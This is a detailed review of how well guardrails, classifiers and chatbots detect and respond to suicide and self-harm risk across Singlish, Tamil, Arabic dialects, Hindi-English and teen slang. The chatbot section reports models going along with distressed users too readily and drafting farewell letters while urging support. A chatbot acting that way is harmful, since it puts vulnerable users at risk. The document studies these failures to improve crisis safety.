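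The 95% intervals that Chua and colleagues report are implausibly narrow. For gpt-oss-safeguard on Singlish ideation, the interval runs from 71.2 to 71.8. With 1,341 texts, even an overall score should have a margin of about two and a half points either way, but the paper gives about a tenth of a point. The team calculated the intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from the texts. The intervals probably reflect the uncertainty in the average of all those draws, which shrinks with every extra draw, even if there are very few texts. If the team made 1,000 draws, a common choice, the real margin for the self-harm scores is roughly nine or ten points either way. The differences between gpt-oss-safeguard's scores on Singlish, Chinese and Malay could then be due to chance. Its 29-point drop from Singlish to Tamil is too large for that, as is LlamaGuard 3's 34-point drop.

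RabakBench also has no standard English version, so it cannot show how much worse a detector performs when people write in Singlish. Chua and colleagues compare WildGuard's 86.1 on ordinary English tests with its average of 47.3 on RabakBench, but a near-zero score in Tamil pulls that average down. WildGuard scored 78.9 in Singlish alone. Even this seven-point difference is weak evidence of the effect of Singlish, because the English tests contained different texts. A team could measure the effect directly by having Singlish speakers rewrite each text in standard English and testing both versions.

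### A phrase with two labels

Chua and colleagues describe a Singlish phrase about train tracks as a common expression of frustration. They report that most guardrails wrongly flag it as serious self-harm, but give no count. However, one example of ideation in their instructions to the labelling models is a sentence about failing exams that uses the same phrase.

A labelling model that followed these instructions would mark such sentences as ideation. A guardrail that flagged one would then be scored as correct, although the paper's discussion treats the same flag as a false alarm. A guardrail that recognised the phrase as venting would be scored as having missed a case of ideation.

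An invented example shows how much the label given to the disputed phrase could change a guardrail's F1 score, even when the guardrail's output stays the same. The guardrail flags 60 of 100 clear self-harm texts, raises 20 false alarms elsewhere, and flags all 20 texts that contain the disputed phrase. Its F1 is about 0.73 if those 20 texts count as ideation and 0.60 if they count as frustration.

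Both labels are defensible. The phrase may usually be harmless, but some people who use it will be at risk, possibly including a student who has just failed an exam. A helpline might want to see every such message. If a homework chatbot responded to each one with a crisis message, its users would soon get annoyed and might ignore the crisis message when they needed it. Young people's exaggerations cause much the same disagreement in other languages.

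The service that will act on the flag should therefore define what counts as a miss, ideally with advice from local counsellors and people who use the phrase. They would need to see the surrounding messages, which RabakBench does not provide. Until someone settles the question, it would help to publish the self-harm scores with and without the disputed texts.

### LionGuard and LionGuard 2

Foo and Khoo trained the original LionGuard on 138,000 comments from Singaporean forums. They had three language models label the comments, then trained a separate classifier for each of seven kinds of harm. Overall, LionGuard did better than the general-purpose systems they tried. Its PR-AUC, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall across all thresholds, was 0.82, compared with 0.68 for OpenAI Moderation.

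For self-harm, however, the scores were 0.507 and 0.488. The data contained only 82 self-harm texts. The test set was 15% of the data, so it probably included about 12 of them, few enough that a single text could account for the difference.

Foo and Khoo also had 95 people check nearly 12,000 of the labels, with three people for each text. The three agreed about self-harm on 95.5% of texts, but this is less reassuring because the category is so rare. At the rate found by the language models, the sample should have contained about seven self-harm texts, but the checkers disagreed on roughly 540. Some checkers may have been careless or unsure of the definition, but others may have seen warning signs that the models missed. It would be worth having a clinician who speaks Singlish review those 540 texts.

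LionGuard 2, which the Singapore government now uses to screen text in its own services, combines a large existing OpenAI model with a small classifier. The OpenAI model converts each text into 3,072 numbers, and the classifier learns from those numbers which texts are harmful. The classifier has about 0.85 million parameters, compared with 8 billion for LlamaGuard 3, and the team can retrain it in under two minutes on an ordinary processor. When Tan and colleagues replaced the OpenAI model with one from Cohere, the overall F1 on the Tamil part of RabakBench fell from 67 to 4.

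The training data were 26,207 texts, more than three-quarters of them from Singaporean forums. Training on local comments alone gave an average F1 of 80, compared with 45 for public English data sets alone. Using both raised the average to 81.5. The local comments therefore contributed nearly all of the benefit, at least for harmful content in general.

On Singlish RabakBench, LionGuard 2 had an overall F1 of 88, compared with 64 for OpenAI Moderation and 61 for LlamaGuard 4. Random misspellings, capitals and punctuation lowered LionGuard 2's score by 1.5 points and OpenAI Moderation's by about 12. But the comparison favours LionGuard 2, because the three language models that labelled its training data also labelled RabakBench, using the same categories. If those models make the same errors in labelling Singlish, LionGuard 2 has probably learned those errors, and the benchmark scores them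 as correct.

Even with this advantage, it was no better than OpenAI Moderation at recognising self-harm ideation, scoring 58.9 against 61.4. LlamaGuard 4 scored 55.1. It did much better than OpenAI Moderation on discriminatory remarks, scoring 72.6 against 43.0. Singaporean forums provide plenty of local insults for training but very few messages from people at risk. To help fill this gap, the team added 924 texts from an English Reddit data set that includes posts from SuicideWatch, but these texts are unlikely to contain much Singlish. A local helpline's chats would probably be a better source.

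Tamil is LionGuard 2's clearest weakness. The model scored 66.6 on RabakBench's translated Tamil texts, while Google's guardrail and LlamaGuard 4 both scored about 73. It also did much worse in Tamil than in Singlish on the benchmark in *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025). Of the 108 Tamil cases that native speakers wrote, it classified only about 44 correctly, fewer than the 72 it would have got right by flagging every case.

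Adding machine-translated training data did not help. A version trained only on Singlish scored 51 on Tamil RabakBench, and adding Malay and Tamil translations reduced this to 23. Tan and colleagues suspect that the translations lost some of the harmful meaning or got the context wrong. They had produced them with GPT-4o mini, which was also used to translate RabakBench, though with more careful instructions. This is another reason to be cautious about RabakBench's Tamil results.

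### Race, country and signs of depression

There appears to be no published comparison of how well detectors recognise suicide risk in African American English. The closest evidence is about depression, and it compares racial groups instead of dialects. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, studied the Facebook posts of 868 English speakers in the US. Half were Black and half White, the two groups were similar in age and gender, and all participants had completed a standard questionnaire on depression severity.

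Earlier research found that people with depression use "I", "me" and "my" more often. Rai and colleagues found this link only among White participants. Black participants used these words more than White participants overall, but no more often when they were more depressed. Several groups of words about despair, worthlessness and feeling like an outsider showed the same pattern.

The team then trained models to predict severity from the posts. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual severity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

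| | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Trained on Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Even the best correlation, 0.39, is modest, accounting for about 15% of the variation in severity. A correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2%.

Training the models on Black participants' posts left the correlation at 0.13, which suggests that unfamiliarity with how these participants write was not the only problem. The lead author told Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, that more data might help. Another possibility is that depression shows less in what Black users post on Facebook.

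De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, emphasises that Facebook posts are public and that Black people who expect prejudice may have more reason to keep signs of mental illness out of them. He adds that the posts give little context and that the study used an old language model. These objections are reasonable. Signs that people keep out of public posts might appear in a private chat with a helpline, so the study's result may not hold for crisis services.

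Dialect could still explain part of the result. One group of words that tracked depression only in White participants contained "mess", "wreck" and "i'ma", a contraction of "I'm going to" that is common in African American English. Many Black participants may use "i'ma" as an ordinary way of talking about the future, while it may be more unusual among White participants. Rai and colleagues did not record who wrote in the dialect, so their data cannot confirm this. Researchers could test the idea by comparing Black participants who use many features of the dialect with those who use few.

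Abdelkadir, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse Perspectives, Divergent Models*, collected tweets from users with depression in seven countries and tested models trained on the usual public data sets. The models did worse for users in the Global South than in the Global North. Pre-trained language models did better than a simpler classifier but still had significant gaps. The cause could be the variety of English, what people consider acceptable to say about their mental health, or what they tweet about.

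We cannot calculate a miss rate for suicide risk from any of these results. A person can be severely depressed without suicidal ideation, and an explicit statement of intent may be easier to recognise across dialects than a slight increase in the use of "I". The studies are still a good reason to test a suicide detector separately on different groups of English speakers.

### Arabic dialects and mixed Hindi and English

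Arabic varies widely, even in common phrases such as "I want", which is "urid" in the formal written language, "biddi" in much of Lebanon and Syria, and "bghit" in Morocco. An Egyptian man would say "ayiz" and a woman "ayza". Many Egyptians typing in Latin letters would write "ayiz" as "3ayez", using 3 for a sound that English lacks. A detector that has learned only the formal phrase for wanting to die could therefore miss the same statement in most people's everyday speech.

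There is hardly any evidence on how often this happens. Raihan and colleagues give only one score per model for their Arabic suicide data, so it is unclear whether the models work less well for Moroccans than for Egyptians. The Lebanese helpline study had encouraging results, but it covered callers in only one country, and a service in Morocco could not assume that the same model would work there. It could test the model on a sample of its own messages labelled by local counsellors.

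Research on text that mixes Hindi and English has advanced slightly further. At least one data set of mixed text made specifically for detecting suicidal ideation has existed since 2021. *Detection of Suicidal Ideation in Code-Mixed Hindi-English Social Media Text* (2025) still describes an acute lack of work on such text compared with English. *A Time-Aware Multilingual Multimodal Framework for Depression Detection on Social Media* likewise reports that almost no studies of depression detection deal with mixed languages.

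The proportion of each language also matters. A data set in which most posts are English with a few Hindi words will not prepare a detector for posts that are nearly all Hindi. A post containing Hindi words is not always mixed, since an English sentence about Indian politics may be full of Hindi names. Developers should report results separately for mostly English, mostly Hindi and evenly mixed messages, because an average could hide a failure in any of them.

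Suicide data in Roman Urdu, which is Urdu typed in Latin letters, is even harder to find. Romanised Hindi data might be a useful substitute. Bokaei and colleagues found that hate speech detection transfers from Urdu to Hindi, and the transfer may be even easier when both are in Latin letters. This may not carry over to expressions of despair, because the two languages draw on different religious and literary vocabulary, which people may use when they talk about death.

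## Slang and coded words for suicide and self-harm

Slang about death changes quickly, and people alter some of it on purpose because they expect software to scan their writing. Coded words, also called algospeak, are substitute spellings, words or symbols for terms a platform may filter. The best-known example is "unalive", which social media users adopted to replace "kill" or "suicide". A detector that can't recognize the word will miss some people at risk, but flagging every use will raise many false alarms because young people now also use it as a joke.

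### Jokes, substitutes and group vocabulary

Emily Litman, who teaches English as a second language in Jersey City, hears students complain that they "feel so unalive" when they lose their phones. This is ordinary exaggeration, and a detector should usually ignore it or at most show a helpline link.

Someone who writes that a friend "unalived himself" may be grieving and hoping for support. People who post about their own suicidal ideation, or who raise awareness, often use "unalive" so that the platform won't hide their posts. Software should respond to it just as it would to "suicide", because removing the post would silence someone who may be asking for help. People also use substitutes where no filter applies. In *Words Left Unspoken*, a study of people supporting someone who had survived a suicide attempt, some participants avoided or replaced the word "suicide" even in conversation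 with a researcher.

Groups that encourage self-harm also develop their own vocabulary. According to *Inside the world of non-suicidal self-injury e-communities*, slang strengthens a group's identity and can hide its activity from outsiders. Moderators may need to remove content that encourages self-harm and stop recommending the group to new people, but they should still offer help to its members, many of whom are probably at risk.

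A word list cannot make these distinctions, because one word can appear in all three settings. Splinter's *Teens are using a secret language on Instagram to talk about self-harm* describes hashtags that carried both encouragement to self-injure and cries for help. Wadham (2025), in a thesis on self-harm posts, disputes that they can be divided neatly into good and bad. A moderator still has to decide what to do with each post, but should base that decision on the whole message and its setting.

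### What happened when Instagram blocked hashtags

The paediatric researcher Megan Moreno told the radio station KNKX that when Instagram banned an obvious hashtag for self-harm, users added a letter to it, and when Instagram blocked the new spelling, they added another.

In *Understanding the Language of Self-Harm on Instagram*, Moreno, Ton and colleagues (2016) examined 201 public posts with one of these respelled tags and looked at the other tags on the same posts. They found 10 ambiguous tags connected with self-harm, some of them ordinary words that an outsider would not suspect. Only a third of the relevant tags triggered a content warning. Searches for a tag used by a wider community around mental illness returned about 900,000 results at first and more than 1.5 million later. *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs*, a systematic review,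 notes that results for each of the tags grew substantially over 150 days. Instagram was growing quickly at the time, so the bans may not have caused the rise.

Stevie Chancellor and her colleagues came closer to measuring the effects of moderation, though they studied communities that promote eating disorders rather than suicide or self-harm. In their 2016 study of 2.5 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014, communities that used respelled versions of moderated tags showed 15% to 30% more participation and support for disordered eating. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) adds that posts under the respelled tags mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts in the wider community did.

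The bans may have made the content worse, as the headline of that announcement suggests. Alternatively, the most unwell or committed members may have been the ones who bothered to learn the new spellings, in which case the bans separated them from the rest without changing what they wrote. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, but in either case the people most in need of help had moved to tags the platform was not monitoring.

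A list of spellings can quickly become outdated. In a follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) analysed more than two million posts from the eating-disorder community. Respellings became more frequent over time and moved further from the original words, and newcomers adopted the most extreme ones. Software that allows for one or two wrong letters would therefore have caught fewer and fewer of these respellings.

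People also kept using plain words for self-harm. University of Georgia's *Adolescents use social media to post about self-injury* describes a later study of more than 1.2 million Instagram posts under five hashtags. Use of three hashtags rose significantly, including the ordinary term for self-harm and an awareness tag. The study's only respelled tag was not among them, so teams that focus on new coded terms should keep tracking the plain ones too.

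Chancellor suggested that Instagram keep the tags searchable, but add links to help organisations to the results page and recommend recovery-related searches instead of similar tags. This would also be fairer to people who use an ambiguous tag innocently. In BuzzFeed News' *Inside The Secret World Of Teen Suicide Hashtags*, a Tumblr executive pointed out that one such tag could mean many other things. Blocking it would hide unrelated posts, while a helpline link would only take up a little space above them.

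### Why people on TikTok change their words

Kendra Calhoun, an anthropologist interviewed in *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (Yates, 2024), found that TikTok users of all backgrounds censor their own language. Those who most feared suppression came mainly from marginalised groups, and many of her examples came from Black, transgender or queer creators. TikTok publishes no statistics showing whether it removes these groups' posts more often. Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators, who tried to predict what the algorithm would flag and to make sure their intended audience could still find their videos.

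Those two aims often conflict. *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms and its impact*, a 2024 paper on harm reduction, warns that coded language can obscure a message or hide it from the people who need it. Wondermind's *Why Won’t Social Media Let Us Talk About Our Feelings?* makes a similar point about clinicians who post online. Someone looking for harmful content can search for the code, while a worried parent who searches for the ordinary word may not find the clinician's advice.

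Research on how coded words affect talk about suicide has only just begun. *Fluent in Algospeak*, a pilot study by Schock, Kuraner and colleagues published in *Traumatology* in 2025, outlines an experiment on whether such words change how severe a sensitive statement seems. The answer matters to crisis services because a human reviewer might take a message less seriously if it contains "unalive" instead of "suicide".

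*A Novel Hashtag Density Method for Identifying Suicide and Self-Harm Content* (Pastro, Ekstein and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find TikTok hashtags where this material is concentrated. Three research assistants used the app's search and its "related hashtags" feature to compile a list of tags. The team then calculated each tag's density, the percentage of its top videos that mentioned or showed suicidal or self-injurious thoughts or behaviour. The method needs no access to TikTok's internal data, and a team could use it in any language its members speak.

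Tags about suicide prevention and self-harm awareness had the highest scores. Pastro and colleagues interpret this as content concealed under positive labels. But a helpline's video about suicide prevention also raises the score, because it mentions suicide. Moderators can use high scores to decide where to look, but somebody still has to watch the videos to find out whether they do harm.

*Digital mental health and hidden support* (2025) examined 400 TikTok posts about self-injury and found that none carried a warning from the platform. The researchers suggest that indirect language may explain this, since 82% of the titles did not mention mental illness. The way they collected the posts may also be part of the explanation, because about three-quarters came from the feed TikTok recommended to a simulated account, and a platform may avoid recommending videos it has already labelled.

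### What young people write in private

Public hashtags are a poor guide to private conversation. *From Imminent Risk to Youth Joking about Suicide and Self-Harm* (Ali, Qadir and colleagues, 2024) studied Instagram messages that Americans aged 13 to 21 had donated for research. The original collection contained 32,055 conversations from 195 people, all of whom had had at least two conversations that made someone feel uncomfortable or unsafe. A keyword search, together with earlier labels, produced 5,001 conversations to check, but only 1,224 used the language of suicide or self-harm. Many of the rest were false keyword matches, such as "die" in "buddies".

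Ali and colleagues divided the 1,224 conversations into 2,019 shorter exchanges, each about a single incident or topic. In 70% of these, the young people were exaggerating, joking or discussing the subject in general. For example, they complained about homework or the heat, or said that a video was killing them. Another 23% concerned a participant's own experiences, and 7% concerned other people. The researchers judged that 203 exchanges, about 10% of the total, disclosed imminent danger.

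Detectors should not exempt people who joke a lot. Of the 151 young people in the final data, 98 had both serious conversations and ones involving exaggeration or humour, 40 had only exaggeration and humour, and 13 had only serious conversations. A detector that ignored habitual jokers would therefore miss most of the people who had serious conversations.

Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, recorded what teenagers typed in any app on their phones, with their knowledge. The team compiled a list of suicide-related terms that included current teenage slang, and staff read all 8,247 entries that the list flagged in one group of 140 participants. About half were related to suicide. Of those, roughly 20% were jokes or exaggeration, and 14.5% expressed the writer's own genuine, current and active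 suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Many of the others were about friends, celebrities, television or the past.

Jokes make up a much smaller share of Bloom and colleagues' data than of the Instagram messages, partly because Bloom and colleagues recruited teenagers at high risk. They also excluded general talk of death, whereas Ali and colleagues counted remarks such as dying of heat. To estimate how many false alarms slang will cause, a developer should sample the service's own users instead of relying on either figure.

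Jokes about suicide were similarly common among teenagers with and without a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, while genuine first-person statements were much more common among those with such a history. This is a good reason to give jokes lower priority, but not to discard them. Bloom and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows which kinds of language precede a crisis, and that even a joke may sometimes signal vulnerability.

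### A classifier for casual and serious use

Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Casual From Critical*, trained a classifier on the same 2,019 Instagram exchanges. It sorts them into three categories: the writer's own experience of suicidal ideation or self-harm, someone else's experience, and hyperbole. The article's text lists 1,262 exchanges about the writer's own experience and 498 of hyperbole, but its table swaps the two numbers. The table is probably right, because it is much closer to Ali and colleagues' counts.

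The best model, a smaller version of BERT called DistilBERT, was 99% accurate at identifying which messages contained suicide or self-harm language. This mostly tests vocabulary, and accuracy fell to 88% when the researchers removed the keywords. Sorting the messages into the three categories was harder. The table shows the results when the model was given each message alone and when it was also given the surrounding 15 to 20 messages.

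| Category | Recall, one message | Recall, with context | F1, one message | F1, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer's own experience | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Someone else's experience | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Hyperbole | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Context helped most with messages about other people. It also helped with some of the writers' own disclosures, because a friend's reply often shows whether to take a remark seriously. The friend might plead with the writer not to do it, for example, or laugh. Even with context, the model missed about one in five disclosures, which is the mistake a crisis service would most want to avoid.

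Qadir and colleagues analysed 83 errors. In 39, the model had classified a real disclosure as hyperbole, and in 15 it had done the reverse. They suggest that a school might send confident detections of personal risk to a counsellor and respond to hyperbole with peer support or educational messages. Because the model mistakes some real disclosures for hyperbole, someone would also need to check much of the text it labels hyperbole.

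The scores are somewhat uncertain. To enlarge the data, the team made reworded copies of the exchanges, some by translating them into German and back. It is unclear from the article whether they did this before or after setting the test data aside. If they did it before, the test data could contain near-copies of training examples, which would make the scores too high. Some labels are also debatable. In the article's example of a disclosure mistaken for hyperbole, the writer appears to be joking about putting off work.

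### Whether language models recognise coded words

Large language models are trained on a vast amount of slang, so they may understand coded words that no list contains. In *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak*, Fillies and Paschke (2024) asked GPT-4 what coded terms on many subjects meant. It identified 79.4% of the terms on their own and 98.5% when it also had an example sentence. But the terms came from published research, and many were probably in GPT-4's training data, so the test does not show how well it would identify new terms.

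Recognising a word is also easier than judging what the writer meant by it. Bloom and colleagues compared their list with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on 171,468 entries, of which 749 were related to suicide. Both found 86% of the suicide-related entries, but the list had a precision of 0.57 and the model 0.36, giving F1 scores of 0.68 and 0.51 respectively. The researchers then asked the model which of the entries flagged by the list were genuine, current statements by the writer, and its F1 score was 0.45. It had particular trouble with a common abbreviation that teenagers use both when they miss a bus and when they are seriously considering suicide.

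The comparison gave the list an advantage, because the team had refined it on other messages from the same kind of teenagers, while the model had only a few examples in its instructions. The model also saw only what each teenager had typed, without the replies from friends that had helped Qadir and colleagues' classifier. No one appears to have repeated the test with the much stronger models of late 2026, so the result does not show that a word list is still better. Entries that passed both the list and GPT-4o mini already distinguished teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour more clearly than entries that passed only the list.

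Context will probably help a model interpret unfamiliar terms. If someone writes that nobody would miss them and then uses a new word for dying, a good model can work out the meaning from the rest of the message, but a message containing only the new word provides no such context. Even the human coders in the study by Bloom and colleagues needed a category for entries whose meaning was unclear. A team could measure how much context helps by collecting terms that appeared after a model's training ended and testing each one alone, in a sentence and in a conversation.

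### Coded words in other languages

Almost all of this evidence is in English. *Suicide and self-harm content on Instagram*, a review, counted only ten studies of such content by the beginning of 2020, according to the University of Otago. It mentions one that used German hashtags, but that study was about pictures of wounds. Bloom and colleagues listed only English terms, and Qadir and colleagues trained only on messages from American English speakers. No study in any other language appears to count coded words for suicide over time or test whether a detector recognises them. The Singlish phrase about train tracks is a traditional idiom, so it provides little evidence about deliberate substitution.

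Translating an English list of coded words would be even less useful than translating a list of ordinary ones, because many codes depend on the spelling or sound of the original. If a school filter blocked "homework", for example, English-speaking pupils might write "gnome work" instead. The Spanish translation of "gnome work" sounds nothing like "deberes", the Spanish for "homework", so Spanish-speaking pupils would invent a different code. Internet users writing in Chinese have long replaced censored characters with others that sound the same, which a filter designed for respelled English words would not detect.

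English codes also enter other languages. Litman's students in Jersey City know "unalive" but may never have heard the word "suicide", so for them the code is the ordinary English term. A student might use it in a Spanish sentence, where a Spanish detector would treat it as noise. The same student might not understand a chatbot or counsellor who asks about "suicidal thoughts". Services that support English learners should therefore test whether people understand their questions, in addition to checking that their software interprets the answers correctly.

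### Keeping a slang list current

Slang lists that adults compile from the internet often include terms that hardly anyone uses. Ali and colleagues took search terms from earlier research, a slang dictionary and a website for parents. They searched 32,055 conversations that participants donated between 2020 and 2022, which could include messages from years earlier. Many of the supposedly secret terms never appeared, including "unalive" and tags known from the earlier Instagram research. Young people may have less need for codes in private messages, or the terms may have been out of date or not yet widespread. The zero counts may be unreliable, though, because the same table also shows no hits for everyday words such as "substance", which is implausible in so many conversations.

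Young people who grew up with the language and still use it with friends are a better source. A service could pay a small group of them, aged about 18 to 25 and from the regions it serves, to review its list every few months. They can explain who uses a term, whether it is usually meant as a joke and what else it means. They should not have to read many distressing messages to do this, and they need someone to talk to if the work upsets them. Trained staff should make decisions about individuals at risk.

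Each entry in a slang list should have a date, a language and region, its known meanings and some harmless examples. Without the date, nobody can tell how far to trust the entry. Parrott, Britt and colleagues, in *Social media and suicide*, validated a list of American English terms from 2018 and 2019 with frontline workers. Such a list is probably still useful for plain expressions, but a team would be unwise to rely on it for 2026 slang.

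Keyword lists need old terms removed as well as new ones added, because a coded word that becomes popular turns into ordinary slang. Suppose a word on the list flags 600 messages in three months and 90 of them show real risk, a precision of 15%. A year later, the word has spread as a joke, and it flags 2,000 messages, of which 40 show risk. Precision has fallen to 2%, but deleting the word could mean missing as many as 40 people. The team should first check how many of the 40 messages another part of the system would catch. If a classifier already flags 37 of them, the team could stop the word from raising a flag by itself and keep it as one of the classifier's signals. The team would then examine the other three messages to see what the classifier had missed.

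The full list should circulate only among people who need it. With a public list of current codes, vulnerable teenagers could find groups that encourage self-harm, and members of those groups would know which words to change next. But keeping the list secret also prevents outsiders from checking it. Qadir and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with the private messages they studied, which other researchers cannot freely use to repeat the work. A company could give the list to vetted researchers and local helplines, and publish the number of entries in each language, the date of the last review and the error rates.

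Some people at risk will never use a term that belongs on any list. *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (2025) cites research showing that many disclose nothing and hide their distress in ordinary conversation. A service that reads only the messages its list flags will miss these people, as well as new slang. Where privacy rules and users' consent allow, reviewers should also read a random sample of unflagged messages in each language. Messages people sent shortly before contacting a counsellor would be especially useful, because new terms are most likely to appear in them.

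## Chatbots: recognising risk and offering help in the user's language

A chatbot has a harder task than a detector that only flags risk, because it must also reply. It can recognise a crisis and still give a useless answer, or reply kindly but give a phone number that does not work in the user's country. Researchers published several large tests of crisis replies in 2026, and the clearest results are for English.

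### From the message to the helpline

Several parts of a chatbot can respond to a sign of risk, and each can fail in a different language. Someone who has been asking for help with a work schedule might add "ya no puedo más".

Developers train the model to recognise distress, ask directly about safety and suggest human help. If most of the training examples are in English, this behaviour may carry over unevenly to Spanish, since Xu and Hu found that two models underestimated the severity of depression more often in Chinese than in English.

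The company running the chatbot then adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. When Anthropic tested its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, it found that some of their responses about suicide and self-harm had become worse. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on its own site, claude.ai. Other companies that build products on the same models write their own prompts, so they would not get this fix automatically.

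A separate classifier may read the conversation and decide whether to show a banner with helplines. It needs to understand the user's language as well as the model does. The guardrails tested in Singapore detected suicidal ideation least well in Tamil, so a Tamil speaker might get a sensible reply from the model but never see the banner.

Crisis banners are unreliable even in English. *What AI chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026) cites a test in which a health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 scenarios involving suicidal ideation. A review, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, describes research in which chatbots sometimes displayed crisis resources in lower-risk cases and missed more obvious ones.

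A filter can also block a chatbot's reply entirely. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) found in *DistressBench* that one model returned no reply in 7.5% of test conversations. The rate was 34.2% when the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% when the conversation was about planning a suicide. The filter was apparently reacting to heated language. Such a filter could easily treat speakers of different languages differently, because what counts as heated varies between languages.

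### When the signs are spread over many messages

People often reveal their situation gradually. In one scenario written for a Spanish-language test, a woman insists she is fine, just a little tired. In passing, she mentions she has not eaten for three days, has given away her cat and has cancelled her therapy because there is no point. A detector that scores each message separately might flag none of hers.

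A hypothetical calculation shows how separate hints can add up. Suppose one conversation in 200 involves someone at risk, and each hint is five times as common in those conversations as in others. The probability of risk is only about 2.5% after one hint, but about 76% after four independent hints. If two of the four are in a language the classifier cannot interpret, its estimate reaches only 11%. Real hints are not independent, because anyone having a bad week may produce several, so the true probability after four would be lower. But a detector that misses half the hints can still lose much more than half of its ability to identify the person at risk.

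This matters particularly for bilingual users. Research on intimate social media posts suggests that someone might discuss a work schedule in English, then switch to Spanish when the conversation becomes personal. A classifier that identifies the language from the first few messages would then treat the most important messages as English.

Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) point out in *VERA-MH* that a chatbot reply that is safe in isolation can be harmful if the chatbot keeps repeating it without dealing with the risk. For example, a chatbot might repeatedly give the same emergency number to a person who has already refused to call it.

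Even experts find it hard to tell when a conversation goes wrong. When clinicians working with Rein and colleagues judged the safety of each turn separately, their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa of about 0.03). They agreed reasonably well about the final reply in the same conversations (kappa of 0.64). A developer training a conversation-level detector will therefore probably get more reliable labels by asking clinicians about specific behaviour in one reply than by asking them to mark every turn as safe or unsafe.

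If a chatbot never asks about suicide, its classifier also has much less information than one applied to the helpline conversations described earlier, in which counsellors or operators often ask directly.

### DistressBench: recognising a crisis and acting on it

For DistressBench, clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations, all in English. In 299 of them the user sends a single message, and in nearly all the others, three. Each conversation has its own list of things a good reply should do, about ten on average, weighted by importance. Three language models judge whether a reply does them. The models' majority verdicts agreed with clinicians somewhat better than the clinicians agreed with one another.

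Rein and colleagues tested 25 models. The best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4%. Muse Spark's lead may come partly from length, since its replies had a median of 747 words, against 320 across all models. A simple adjustment for length moved it from first to seventh, though this may be too harsh, because naming a helpline or making a safety plan takes words. Long replies could still be a problem for someone in distress, especially someone reading in a second language.

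In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step that the clinicians wanted for connecting the user to help. However, when the researchers examined 200 of these incomplete cases, they found that 77% still named a crisis line or emergency service. Only 5.5% offered no route to human help, and 18% offered none in the final reply. These last two figures correspond to roughly 2% and 6% of all recognised crises.

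Recognition was the larger problem for some models. Llama 4 Maverick met only 20.2% of the recognition criteria, while the best model met 93.3%. Across all 25 models, about a third of the conversations had at least one recognition criterion that the model did not fully meet. The 35.3% figure excludes these conversations.

Models averaged 68.5% on conversations with several messages and 74.2% on single messages. The longer conversations may have been harder, or their criteria more demanding. The judges also scored only the final reply, and in about a fifth of the incomplete multi-turn cases, the model had suggested human help earlier in the conversation but not in that reply.

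Long conversations contain many more than three messages, so the same team also collected 20 transcripts of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make a small Google model fail. The team recorded at least one serious failing in 18 of them, most often that the model went along with the user too readily. Because there were few transcripts and the testers were trying to cause failures, the results can't be used to estimate how often this happens in normal use, but they suggest that a model can pass short tests and still fail in a long conversation.

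The referral criteria are based on American crisis services. Anyone translating the conversations into Hindi would also have to rewrite the criteria, or a model would score well for referring people in Delhi to an American helpline.

### Longer simulated conversations

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a much larger test on 31 August 2026. Language models simulated 157 users with suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania in more than 50,000 conversations, which averaged about 20 messages each. The test covered 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026 and measured 14 kinds of behaviour.

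The newer models almost never encouraged or facilitated suicide, and they directed people to human support much more often than older ones. They still tended to treat a worrying request as a practical task, for example by helping with a farewell letter or a story that seemed to be about the user's own suicide. According to Axios' *Study*, a model could urge the user to seek support and supply the troubling text in the same reply. Such a reply would pass a test that only checks for a helpline number.

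Transluce also compared the consumer apps with the same developers' models accessed directly, as they are by other companies' software. Apart from the banners, the apps were not generally safer. Anthropic largely solved its problem with a better system prompt, but the two results may not conflict, because Anthropic was correcting particular weaknesses in two models while Transluce was comparing many kinds of behaviour. If banners are the main extra protection in an app, it matters a good deal whether they appear in every language the app accepts.

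VERA-MH, the test by Belli and colleagues, also uses a language model to play the user. It has 100 invented people with different levels of risk, including ten with none. The recommended setup is two conversations of up to 30 turns with each person. A second model answers up to 35 questions to judge whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the person to human care, was supportive and was clear about its limits. The test considers only the text of the conversation, so the quality of a banner, including whether it shows the right number, does not affect the result.

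The judging appears reliable, at least in the conversations that people have checked. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues had clinicians rate 90 conversations using an earlier version of the test. Agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between their consensus and the judging model, on a scale where 1 is perfect. All the clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test. They gave mixed ratings for how realistic the simulated users were, and realism may also be a problem for versions in other languages. A model asked to play a distressed teenager in Tamil might write like a translated textbook, which would make the test easier for the chatbot or simply different.

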